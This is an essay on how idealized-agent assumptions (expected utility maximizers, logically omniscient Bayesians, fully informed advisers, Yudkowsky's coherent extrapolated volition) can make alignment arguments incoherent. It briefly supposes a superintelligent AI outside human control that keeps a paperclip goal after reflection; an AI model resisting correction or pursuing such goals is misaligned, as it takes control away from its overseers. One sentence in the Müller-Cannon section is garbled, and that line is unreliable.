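# How idealized-agent assumptions can make alignment arguments incoherent

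## What an ideal agent is, and when assuming one leads to contradiction

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act in line with human values and intentions. Much of its reasoning concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so researchers often argue about an ideal agent, meaning an imagined agent with perfect information, perfect reasoning or perfectly consistent preferences. Economists and philosophers used such agents long before computer scientists did. An ideal agent can serve as a simplified model of how people or machines behave, or as a standard for how they should behave. No actual person or machine fits the description, but the idealization can still be useful, as it is in physics. It causes problems when a conclusion depends on a part of the description that is false of real agents, or when no possible agent could fit the description.

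Four alignment arguments each assume some kind of ideal agent. The first is that an AI should follow our extrapolated values, meaning what we would want if we knew more and reasoned better. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" is the best-known version. The second is that any sufficiently capable agent will maximize expected utility, because inconsistent preferences expose an agent to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it worse off than refusing them all. Third, some work on self-improving AI assumes that an agent can prove that the more capable successor it builds will be safe. The fourth is the hope that an AI unsure of what people want will let them correct it or switch it off, because their corrections give it information about what they want.

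### Maximizing expected utility and updating beliefs

An expected utility maximizer values outcomes on one fixed scale and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when she thinks the chance of rain is 60 percent. Carrying the umbrella is a nuisance but keeps her dry, so she scores it 5 whether or not it rains. If she leaves it at home, she scores 0 for getting wet and 10 for a dry walk with free hands. Leaving it is therefore worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so she should take it.

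A utility scale has to record how strongly she prefers one outcome to another, not just how she ranks them. Suppose she rates the nuisance at 4, the soaking at 2 and the free-handed walk at 8. The ranking is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella is now worth 4.4 and taking it is worth 4, so the advice reverses. Multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, changes none of her choices. Decision theorists today usually treat these scores as a measure of preference, not of pleasure or selfish gain, so someone who would rather give money away than spend it on dinners can be an expected utility maximizer.

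Bayes' rule governs how her probabilities change with evidence. Suppose she hears a forecast of dry weather, from a forecaster who predicts "dry" before 80 percent of the days that turn out dry and before 30 percent of the days that turn out wet. Before she switches on the radio, her beliefs look like this:

| | Forecast "dry" | Forecast "rain" |
|---|---|---|
| It rains | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| It stays dry | 0.32 | 0.08 |

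Once she hears "dry", she sets the right-hand column to zero. The two remaining numbers add up to 0.50, so she divides each by 0.50 to make them sum to 1 again. The chance of rain is now 0.36. Leaving the umbrella is worth 0.64 × 10 = 6.4 on her original scores, and she leaves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls the two steps zeroing and rescaling. In symbols, the probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E is P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), here 0.3 × 0.6 / 0.5. The ratio between the remaining possibilities, 18 to 32, doesn't change, because the forecast is "dry" in both.

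### Why a standard Bayesian knows all of logic

A Bayesian spreads a total probability of 1 over all the possibilities she considers, and the probability of a statement is the total she assigns to the possibilities in which it is true. A logical truth is true in every possibility, so its probability is 1. If B follows from A, then B is true in every possibility where A is true, so B must be at least as probable as A. A Bayesian who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore be certain of every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has proved.

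An agent is logically omniscient if it is certain of every logical truth and of every logical consequence of what it believes. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, count logical omniscience among the most widely discussed idealizations in orthodox Bayesianism.

*How to apply Rates of Incoherence to Uncertainty about Logic and Mathematics* (2019) quotes a well-known example that the statistician Leonard Savage gave in 1967, in which a person has to bet on a remote digit of π. The definition of π determines the digit, so a perfect Bayesian gives the correct value probability 1 and the other nine probability 0. A person who has not computed the digit gives each value a probability of 1/10, which looks sensible but violates the theory. Her doubt is an example of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about something that follows from what she already knows but that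 she has not worked out. Savage thought that some departures from the theory were "inevitable, and some even laudable", since the computation might cost more than the prize. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 2012), which dates from 1967, opens with the same passage.

Bayesians have weakened the requirement in steps. One weaker version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lets a person assign no probability to some statements and requires only that any probability she does assign to a logical truth be 1. But the bettor's probability of one in ten for the digit still violates this rule. Other Bayesians keep the full requirement and read it as a description of how beliefs would be if all were ideal, which leaves open what a person with limited time ought to do next. That is a reasonable defence of the ideal agent as a standard, but it gives little help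 in predicting what a real machine will do.

### Harmless, misleading and contradictory idealizations

A physicist who wants to know how a block slides down a slope may start by assuming there is no friction. On a 30-degree slope, the block would then accelerate at about 4.9 metres per second squared. With a friction coefficient of 0.01 the figure is about 4.8, and with 0.05 it is about 4.5. The frictionless answer is slightly wrong for any real surface, but it is close if the surface is smooth. A harmless idealization is an assumption like this one, which is false of the real case but can be gradually relaxed without overturning the conclusion. Some Bayesians defend their theory by analogy with this practice of adding realism one step at a time.

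Harmlessness is always relative to a conclusion, though. On a rough enough plank the block does not move at all.

Savage's bet can illustrate a misleading idealization. Suppose the bettor wins ten dollars for naming the right digit, and let dollars stand in for utility. If thinking is free, she should compute the digit. A blind guess is worth one dollar on average, so computing gains her nine dollars, and she should guess once the computation costs more than that. The assumption that thinking is free could be true of some agent, such as someone who had memorized the digit, but it is misleading because removing it changes the advice. Whether it misleads in a given case depends on what thinking costs there, which one can measure.

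A contradictory idealization is an assumption that no agent could satisfy, or a set of assumptions in one argument that no agent could satisfy together. Measurement is irrelevant to such an idealization. One way to arrive at one is to push a good quality to its limit. As a sphere grows, its ratio of surface area to volume falls towards zero, but there is no infinitely large sphere whose ratio is zero. The philosopher of science John Norton warns in *Infinite Idealizations* that badly behaved limits can lead to "the attribution of properties to systems that cannot exist at all". Similarly, for every reasoner one can describe, there may be another who is better informed, but none who is better informed than all the rest.

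### Arguments that need one agent to be two things

Contradictions are harder to spot when each assumption is possible alone. A clear example comes from a 1960s dispute about free choice. The philosopher Michael Scriven had argued that some human choices are unpredictable in principle. He imagined a predictor trying to forecast the choice of an avoider, whose strongest wish is not to be predicted. The avoider copies the predictor's calculation, sees the result, and does the opposite, so even the best possible predictor fails.

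Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that Scriven's argument relies on a hidden premise, that there is a predictor and an avoider who can each calculate enough against the other. The predictor's failure is interesting only if he had the time and memory to finish his calculation, since otherwise a better predictor might have succeeded. The avoider can do the opposite of what is predicted only if he finishes too. But how much each must calculate depends on how much the other does. Some predictor could calculate enough against any given avoider, and some avoider could against any given predictor, but it does not follow that there is a pair in which both can. The premise is easy to miss because "both can in principle do enough to finish" can mean either this weaker claim or the premise itself. Allowing the avoider unlimited calculation does not help, because the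 predictor may then have it too, and neither ever stops unless the premise is true after all. Lewis and Richardson did not prove the premise false, but they saw no reason to accept it and took Scriven's conclusion as a reason to reject it.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a similar objection to a standard argument for the danger of AI. The argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so the AI's goals might be ruinous for us. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only on different readings of "intelligence". They take the first to be about general intelligence, the human kind and more of it, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them. They take the second to be about instrumental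 intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one already has. An agent that can reconsider its goals is conceivable, and so is one that never does, but they say the argument needs the same agent to be both.

One can answer a charge of this form by describing a single agent that fits every step of the argument. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, tries to do so with an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. This AI can ask whether it should care about ecosystems instead, but it judges the answer by the number of paperclips. Switching goals would usually mean fewer paperclips, so after reflecting it keeps its goal. Instrumental intelligence then suffices for both premises. Müller and Cannon had considered this reply and doubted it, pointing to programs that play chess and Go at superhuman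 level and threaten nobody. But the definition of instrumental intelligence they quote is about achieving goals in a wide range of environments, and a chess program operates in only one.

Häggström seems to me-free readers of the exchange to have the better of it.

On the charge of contradiction, Häggström has the better argument. He leaves open the possibility of objective moral truths that would move any sufficiently intelligent agent, whatever its goal. But the agent he describes has a single final goal, sees it clearly and judges everything by it, which makes it very nearly an expected utility maximizer. His argument thus avoids contradiction by relying more heavily on the claim that capable agents will be like that.

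### Three meanings of "incoherent"

An argument is incoherent when its assumptions contradict one another, as those in Scriven's argument may. "Incoherent" also has two other uses that don't apply to arguments.

Preferences are incoherent when they break the axioms of expected utility theory. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has incoherent preferences, because no set of scores for the drinks could match all three preferences. Bayesians use the word similarly for beliefs. A person who is 75 percent confident that a statement is true and 30 percent confident that it is false would consider $75 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the statement is true, and $30 a fair price for one that pays $100 if it is false. If she buys both for $105, exactly one will pay, so she loses $5 whether or not the statement is true.

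"Incoherent" can also describe behaviour that varies from run to run. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) give a model the same task many times and split its error into bias, the error in its average result, and variance, the scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, from 0 to 1. For coding tasks, they measure error as the squared distance from passing every test. If a task has a single test, a model that fails it every time has an error of 1, all of it bias, and an error-incoherence of 0. A model that passes nine times in ten has an error of 0.1, made up of 0.01 bias and 0.09 variance, and an error-incoherence of 0.9. The second model is far better but has the higher error-incoherence, because the measure describes the make-up of a model's failures and not how often it fails.

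The three properties need not occur together. A chatbot that chose tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea on each of a thousand runs would have incoherent preferences, but its behaviour would be perfectly regular, and we could reason about it without contradicting ourselves.

### How common utility maximization is in alignment research

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (August 2026) reported in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that 87 percent of the 94 alignment papers they reviewed use utility maximization, "implicitly or explicitly", as part of their technical framework. They also found that 82 percent treat preferences as a stand-in for values, and 79 percent never define or describe what they mean by values. To select the papers, they started from four much-cited papers on training language models and other systems from human feedback, and collected 576 papers from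 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count, dropped those that mention value alignment only in passing, and had two annotators read each of the remaining 94.

The annotators agreed on the utility question 84.2 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, averaged only 0.365. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all the answers are the same, and a version that adjusts for this gave 0.685, so the figure is rough but still has some value.

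How the sample was built matters more. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their verdicts as a numerical reward, and training pushes the first model towards high-reward answers. Smart and colleagues count this as utility maximization and say the high figure is therefore unsurprising. All four of their starting papers concern this kind of training, and they don't claim to have covered the whole field.

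Training a system with a reward is also a weaker commitment than expecting the finished system to maximize expected utility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) separates the idea that human behaviour approximately maximizes a utility function from the idea that rational agency consists in maximizing expected utility. According to the paper, alignment researchers have often recognized that people fall short of expected utility theory while assuming that sufficiently advanced AI will comply with it. The 87 percent is a count of methods, so it doesn't show how many of those 94 papers share that assumption.

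## Philosophical arguments against the fully informed observer

The proposal that an AI should do what we would want if we knew more resembles several theories in moral philosophy that define what is good by the reactions of an ideal figure. On these theories, the figure's reaction makes something good, whereas a well-informed adviser such as a food critic only helps us find restaurants that would be good without her. If the ideal figure could not exist, or would have no settled reaction, the definition does not determine what is good.

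### Three ideal figures

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth applied the idea to moral judgments. On Firth's view, calling an act right means claiming that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine all of them, has no personal stake or passion, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth left out moral knowledge because it would be circular to define a right act as one approved by someone who already knows what is right.

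Fully informed observer theories base morality on the attitudes such an observer would have, not on anyone's actual attitudes. This is part of their appeal, because they don't require moral facts that exist apart from all minds, yet a thief still cannot make theft right by approving of it.

Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986) deals with the narrower question of what is good for a particular person. His ideal figure is that same person with full and vivid information about herself and her situation, and no errors in her reasoning. Her good is whatever this informed self would want her actual self to want or pursue. David Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) gives two examples of why informed desires look like a better guide than actual ones. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible, and someone who has never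 tasted pineapple may have no desire for it even though he would love it.

Railton also wanted a person's good to be something that could matter to her, since a good she didn't care about, however well she understood it, would be "intolerably alienating". Noggle describes the same intuition in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, where he says that the goals by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own.

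In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith claims that a person has a reason to do something if her perfectly rational self would want her to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) explains why this might support morality. Smith was optimistic that all agents would arrive at the same desires if they had full information and resolved the conflicts among the desires they started with. A cruel man would then have a reason to stop being cruel, whatever he wants now.

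### Knowing what every life is like

Railton's adviser has to compare the lives open to a person, so she must know what each would be like. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach was "unworkable" because nobody could have this knowledge, though he defended idealization fifteen years later.

Suppose Maria, who is eighteen, can either enter a convent or stay in the city and one day run a bar. Her adviser could read a complete report on each life. But if people can know some experiences, such as thirty years of daily prayer, only by having them, the adviser would still have to guess what those experiences are like.

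If the adviser lives both lives, the order affects what she learns. If she runs the bar first, she enters the convent as a woman who has run a bar, which is not the life Maria is considering. The reverse order has the same problem, because she then comes to the bar as a former nun. Ten lives can be lived in 3,628,800 different orders, and each might leave the adviser with a different ranking.

Besides this indeterminacy, there is also a contradiction. Sobel recalls the 1994 paper's example of trying to know what all of one's possible first kisses would be like. After many kisses, a person can no longer experience one as somebody who has never kissed anyone. No single continuous life could contain every possible first kiss as a first kiss, because only one can come first. The same is true of any life that depends on not having lived the others.

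Sobel did not think the problem would be solved by having the adviser forget each life before starting the next and recover all her memories at the end. She would meet every life fresh, but she would still have to compare them afterwards, when she remembers them all. An adult may remember that the dark terrified her when she was five and still be unable to recover the terror. The adviser's judgment could also depend on her character when the memories return. She might find the bar shabby if she still has a nun's outlook, or the convent a waste if she thinks like a bar owner.

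This version of the fully informed observer is contradictory if she must be both acquainted and unacquainted with the other lives at the same moment. If she only needs to remember those lives in the ordinary way, such an adviser is possible, but her verdict may depend on who is remembering them.

### Many informed voices

Even if full information were possible, one person might therefore have several fully informed selves who disagree. Someone has to combine their opinions, and the obvious methods don't always work. Suppose three informed versions of Maria rank three lives, from best to worst:

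| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | Convent | Bar | Farm |
| Second version | Bar | Farm | Convent |
| Third version | Farm | Convent | Bar |

Two of the three versions prefer the convent to the bar, two prefer the bar to the farm, and two prefer the farm to the convent. Each version has coherent preferences, but a majority vote among them produces a circle. Requiring unanimity avoids the circle but leaves all three lives unranked.

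This indeterminacy may be limited. If all three versions rank a life of constant pain last, the theory can rank it last too. A defender can say that some other lives are not comparable, just as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. That is a fair reply for a theory of well-being, which needn't rank every life, but it helps less if the theory was supposed to choose between the convent and the bar.

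Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a related problem that doesn't come from missing information. A person's preferences may change with the life she chooses, so that whichever life she picks, she then prefers the other. For example, she might want to be single once married and married once single. Knowing this beforehand wouldn't settle which set of preferences should decide. Bykvist points out that the difficulty also affects theories that use preferences only to break ties between equally worthy lives.

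### An adviser who has become someone else

Sobel also worried that the adviser might think an ordinary life is not worth living. Many people say they would rather die than live with severe brain damage. An adviser who has grown used to understanding everything might feel much the same about having Maria's mind, and so want her dead.

The adviser's verdict is consistent and clear, but it has no authority for Maria because she has no reason to accept it. One can reply that the adviser is supposed to consider what is good for Maria as she is, and that Maria does not suffer from lacking powers she never had. Full information alone neither makes an adviser despise ordinary people nor prevents it. But requiring her to be fond of limited minds would mean choosing her for the answers she gives.

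In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati raises the question of authority more generally by asking whether a person could take in all this information and still be the same evaluator. What a life is like depends on the traits of the person living it. The adviser needs some devotion and obedience to appreciate the convent as a devout and obedient woman would, and she may need a taste for noise and argument to appreciate the bar. A being that could take up every such point of view would have either no particular character or one quite unlike Maria's.

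The objection leaves the defender with a choice. If the adviser must remain Maria in every respect that affects how she evaluates things, while also seeing each life as a different sort of person would, then the description is contradictory. Dropping the requirement that she remain Maria removes the contradiction, but it is then unclear why her preferences should settle what is good for Maria. (The philosopher Derek Baker has argued for a different contradiction, that an omniscient agent could not deliberate at all.)

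Some changes of character don't take away authority. People who leave a strict sect, for example, often welcome the change in their values. Rosati later tried to separate the changes we welcome from those we don't. On her "two-tier" view, as Sobel describes it, what is good for a person depends on what she would desire under conditions that she herself finds authoritative, at least when she is sober and aware. Maria might then accept a week's visit to the convent as a good way to inform her choice, but reject the authority of a mind that had lived ten thousand lives. A drawback is that what is good for her now depends partly on which conditions she happens to accept.

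Another response is to require the ideal agent to have less information. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams required only that the agent have no false beliefs, and that David Lewis required completely accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth. An adviser who knows the facts relevant to one choice could at least exist. But it is hard to know when to stop adding facts. A patient may want an operation after hearing its success rate, change her mind on hearing about the recovery, and change it back on learning what happens without surgery. If her preference settles down as she learns more, perfect information is a harmless idealization for this choice. If each new fact can reverse it, any stopping point is arbitrary, and there may be no final verdict for her opinions to approach.

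### What idealizing is for

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) grants, for the sake of argument, that an idealized agent would give the right answers. Enoch asks why anyone who thinks desires create value should prefer idealized desires to people's actual desires.

His main example is a watch. It makes sense to clean a watch and charge its battery because there is a correct time, which the watch may get wrong. But if the correct time were whatever the watch showed, a watch with a dying battery would be as accurate as any other, and repairing it would change the time rather than help anyone find it. Similarly, it makes sense to give the adviser more facts if she is trying to discover what is good. Firth, Railton and Smith hold that there is no independent truth for her to discover, so they seem to have no reason to give her more facts.

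Enoch considered several other justifications. One is that the theory matches our judgments about cases. This counts in its favour, but many theories could be built to match those judgments, and Enoch wanted a separate reason for choosing this one. Lewis had suggested that the theory follows our ordinary practice, since we try to imagine an option fully when we are unsure whether it is good for us. Enoch thought this practice made sense only because people believe, perhaps wrongly, that they are finding out about a value that is already there. He made an exception for someone who openly proposes to replace our ordinary idea of value with a better one, since that person can choose to keep the useful parts of the old practice. Sobel points out that many of the best-known defenders of idealization made this kind of proposal, which somewhat weakens Enoch's conclusion.

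The watch argument is an objection to the ideal agent's authority. It would apply even if she were clearly possible and gave a single answer to every question.

Sobel replies that the independent truth the adviser tracks is about what each option would be like, not about its value. For example, testers who want to find out which flavour of ice cream a person likes best could have her rinse her mouth between samples, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste does not always spoil the same flavour. They could do all this without knowing which flavour she will choose. Each precaution gives her a more accurate experience of the ice cream, and her liking can still be what makes one flavour her favourite.

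Sobel adds that a desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for the real thing. In Williams's example, a man wants to drink from a glass that he believes contains gin but that actually contains petrol. Telling him about the petrol does not replace his standards with someone else's.

Enoch also argued that these theories should start from actual desires, because only those connect a person's good with the person as she is. Sobel finds this unconvincing. We ask locals which restaurants are good without worrying that the desires we form after hearing their answers will be alien to us. People are sometimes more alienated from desires they already have, such as an unwanted craving.

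Sobel seems right about information, at least where a person's own well-being is concerned. The ice-cream test is harder to extend to the ideal figure's other qualities. Firth's observer is impartial, but someone can have an accurate idea of what something would be like without being impartial, just as a jealous man may know exactly how happy his rival would be.

Sobel's justification for idealizing is also hard to reconcile with his earlier work. He writes that idealizing is justified because it promises a "perfect forecast" of each option, and that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it cannot provide one. His 1994 paper had argued that nobody could have such a forecast of every life. Sobel acknowledges the problem and says he does not aim to solve it, though he still considers informed-desire theories the most plausible available. It is easier to defend the weaker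 claim that a desire usually deserves more trust when it rests on a more accurate picture of the option. One can accept this claim without believing in a perfectly informed adviser, but it no longer defines what is good.

Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and Joe Carlsmith, in writing related to AI, has since raised similar doubts about the authority of idealized values.

### The conditional fallacy

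An ideal version of a person may also be a poor guide because becoming ideal changes the situation. Robert Shope named this problem the conditional fallacy in 1978, and Robert Johnson applied it to reasons for action in the 1990s. Consider the following definition, which Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, calls naïve subjectivism:

*A person has a reason to do X if and only if she would be motivated to do X if she were fully informed and fully rational.*

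Suppose a woman has an unexplained pain in her chest. She has an excellent reason to find out what is causing it. If she were fully informed, she would already know the cause and have no motive to find out. The definition therefore implies that she has no reason to see a doctor. She has this reason only because she lacks information, but the definition bases her reasons on what would motivate her if she were fully informed. To meet it, she would have to know everything and still be trying to learn something, which no agent could do.

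Smith used another case, adapted from Gary Watson. A squash player has just suffered a humiliating defeat and is so angry that she wants to hit her opponent in the face with her racquet. A perfectly rational version of her would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player walks over, she will lose control and hit him. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, uses the case to compare two ways of consulting an ideal self. On the exemplar model, the player should do what her ideal self would want to do, which is to shake hands. On the advisor model, she should do what her ideal self would want *her* to do, given how angry she is, which is to leave the court and calm down.

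Some players do lose calmly, so the exemplar is possible, but the exemplar's advice is still wrong. The assumption of perfect self-control is therefore misleading here without being contradictory.

Railton's definition already has the form of advice, since it asks what the informed person would want her actual self to want. This form solves a problem that making the agent less ideal does not. Robertson describes Emma, whose brain prevents her from ever reasoning soundly. A pill would cure her, but it causes extreme and everlasting pain in anyone who can reason soundly about even one question. Emma has every reason to take it, but a version of her who could reason soundly, even about this alone, would not want to. The case is a problem for Williams even though he required only that a person could reach the decision by sound reasoning from her existing motives. An adviser who considers Emma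 as she is would tell her to take the pill.

### Where advice still fails

The case of the woman with chest pain shows one limit of the adviser model. Her fully informed adviser knows which drug she needs, and so might want her to skip the tests and take it. But the woman doesn't know this, and it would be reckless of her to want a heart drug for no reason she could give. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that a person's informed self cannot want her to have a desire that would be irrational for her to have. We therefore have to specify how she could rationally come to have the desire. The information her informed self could reliably convey to her then limits what it can reasonably want for her.

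Describing the channel as a real conversation causes a new problem. Kate Manne has defended the view that a person has a reason to do something only if she would be at least somewhat motivated to do it after an ideal adviser had reasoned with her. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, offers a counterexample called Ms. Introvert. She gets lonely if she goes too long without talking to anyone, but any conversation exhausts her for weeks. She is lonely now, and an old friend is in town, so she has a good reason to call. But talking to the adviser first would exhaust her and leave her with no motivation to call.

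Ms. Introvert's case is another instance of the conditional fallacy, since meeting the adviser removes the loneliness that gave her the reason. Manne had answered simpler versions of the fallacy by allowing the conversation to be brief. An adviser could ask a man whether he would like to know what is really in his glass, and stop before telling him. Hyun replies that we can imagine even the shortest exchange wearing Ms. Introvert out. Her case does not count against theories like Railton's and Smith's, in which the adviser only watches from outside.

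The advisor model may also weaken the link between reasons and motivation that made these theories attractive. Johnson objected that the model connects reasons with advice, and that an advisor's wish for someone else to act is not a motive to act. The squash player may be too angry to see why she should leave. Her advisor sees why, but is not angry and has no need to leave, so it can look as if the reason moves neither of them.

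Sobel made a similar point in 2001 about what he called fragile reasons, which a person has but her ideal adviser lacks. He imagined a food that a person is glad to have tasted once but never wants again. Someone who has not tried it has a reason to try it, but the adviser, who has tasted it, does not.

Robertson replies that this does not break the link between reasons and motivation. Williams's claim was that if a person has a reason, it would move her in some possible situation, which need not be one in which she has the reason. In symbols, P → ◇Q is compatible with ¬◇(P ∧ Q), where ◇ means "it is possible that". A woman who is sitting down can stand up, even though she cannot sit and stand at once. In the food example, it is enough that someone who had not tried the food could hear about it and be tempted.

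Tubert defends a stronger link, on which a consideration is a reason for a person to act in her circumstances only if she could act on it in those circumstances. The squash player meets this condition if she could notice how angry she is and walk away because of it. This is a good answer to the charge that the advisor model has nothing to do with motivation, but it requires the advisor to know what the player can notice and to recommend nothing beyond that.

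The adviser also has to decide which of the person's desires to correct and which to accept. She should not humour the man who wants to drink the petrol, but she should consider whether he likes gin. Tubert proposes separating desires that depend on other desires from those that don't. If I want to take the number 5 bus only because I think it goes to the beach, an adviser who knows it doesn't can disregard that desire. But if I simply woke up wanting to be at the beach, she has to accept that as part of my circumstances.

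That works well for buses, but it is a problem for Smith's hope of showing that everyone has the same moral reasons. On Tubert's account, if a man's wish to dominate people depends on no other desire, the advisor must consider it when she tells him what to do. She might still advise against acting on it, perhaps because of his other desires, but her advice now depends on the desires he happens to have. Tubert concludes that the advisor model can account only for reasons connected with a person's own motives.

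Smith needed all ideal advisers to end up agreeing, whatever desires they started with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Joyce accepts Smith's account of reasons but denies that they would agree, because the desires a person ends up with depend on those she started with. If Joyce is right, ideal advisers may still be possible, and each may have a clear opinion, but they would disagree, so there would be no single answer to what everyone has reason to do. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith concluded that *The Moral Problem*, published thirty years earlier, had given the wrong account of how reasoning can be used to criticize a person's most basic desires. He now thinks a more promising account can be found in the nature of agency.

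## Arguments against extrapolating human values

Michael Smith hoped that everyone's ideal adviser would give the same advice. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should find and act on whatever idealized versions of everyone alive would agree on. CEV is the best-known form of idealized extrapolation, which means working out what idealized versions of people would value.

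### What the AI would extrapolate

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. His decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

The AI would work out what we would want if we knew more, as in Fred's case, and if we thought faster. A man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a simpler way after another week's thought. The AI would also model us as more like the people we wish we were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Lastly, the AI would model us as having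 "grown up farther together", because people form their values partly by dealing with one another.

Three quantities describe how well an extrapolation has gone. Spread is unpredictability, such as a 30 percent chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, such as when someone would refuse a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, and it ranges from short, where they would agree as soon as they heard the explanation, to long, where they would find the result incomprehensible.

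In this proposal, wishes are coherent when many people's volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and few people strongly disagree. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might therefore outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. If our distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, the AI should not force cheesecake on anyone now, but it might stop people from destroying the cheesecake that already exists. Within days, Yudkowsky decided that these rules about influence didn't belong in the starting procedure, because requiring broad agreement could make the procedure's mistakes too hard to correct.

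Where people's volitions diverge, the AI would leave the options open rather than force agreement, and if the volitions were too chaotic, it would shut down. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account of the proposal, gives the example of an AI that finds near-universal agreement against turning people into paperclips and no agreement about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings.

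### Why Yudkowsky preferred a procedure to a list

Yudkowsky objected to the simpler plan of writing down the right values and building an AI that follows them, because he thought any such list would be too short. If human psychology contained 245 separate drives and the programmers copied only ten, the AI would act with no regard for the other 235. If the ten included safety but not liberty, the AI might protect people by locking them up.

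The programmers might also be wrong about the ten. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence and give it the goal of glorious death in battle. A procedure based on what the Greeks would want after learning more and hearing more arguments would give them a chance to escape their mistake. People who disagree about values may also be able to agree on a procedure, much as two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree on how to measure it.

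For these reasons CEV was only an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure used first to decide what should replace it. Railton's theory defines a person's good by her adviser's wishes, but CEV need only find a good next step. Yudkowsky accepted that different starting procedures might lead to different endpoints, each the best by its own standard. He didn't mind, so long as the result was "a Nice Place to Live". But someone has to judge whether the result is nice, and every endpoint would pass if judged by its own standard.

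### The glass of bleach

Years later, Yudkowsky explained the basic operation with a man who reaches for a glass of bleach, believing it is water. An AI with an accurate model of him predicts that he will drink it. To help him, the AI has to separate what he values from what he believes. It then replaces his beliefs with its own, more accurate ones and runs the model again. In the second run, he still wants water but knows the glass contains bleach, so he puts it down.

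Everything depends on the separation. Two very different people would reach for the same glass:

| Believes the glass contains | Wants to drink | Does now | Would do if he knew the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Water | Drinks it | Puts it down |
| Bleach | Bleach | Drinks it | Drinks it |

We dismiss the second man because we know a lot about what people want. An AI would need that knowledge too, because behaviour alone does not determine a person's values, as a later proof shows. The bleach case is also easy because the mistake concerns one plain fact. But calling a colleague a coward both describes and condemns him, and it is unclear how much of that an AI should treat as a belief to correct. Yudkowsky acknowledged that an accurate model of a human being would be messy, and that getting a coherent utility function out of it would take more than replacing its beliefs and running it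 forward.

### The philosophers' objections and a parliament of selves

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson asked whether Sobel's objections to the fully informed adviser also count against CEV. They noted that a definition of a person's good must give the right answer in every case, whereas an AI needs only a reasonably accurate way to find out what she values. The AI's method could therefore tolerate some vagueness that would make the definition fail.

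They then considered adapting a method from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had suggested a parliament for people unsure which moral theory is true. The AI would simulate many versions of one person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions would serve as delegates, who would vote and trade with one another to settle disagreements between versions. No single adviser would have to go through Sobel's cycle of forgetting and recovering memories, which he also feared might drive her insane.

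Muehlhauser and Williamson were less sure that a parliament would help with an adviser who finds ordinary lives not worth living. They also saw a new difficulty in that no delegate would have lived all the lives under discussion, so each might misjudge the lives it had not lived. Another was that if most of the possible lives would drive the person mad, choosing delegates at random could produce a majority who were mad. Finally, simulations detailed enough to be useful might themselves be beings with moral claims.

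Voting is also a problem, because majority votes among Maria's three informed versions produced a cycle. Trading can break the cycle if one version cares much more than the others, but the parliament then needs a common scale to compare how much each version cares.

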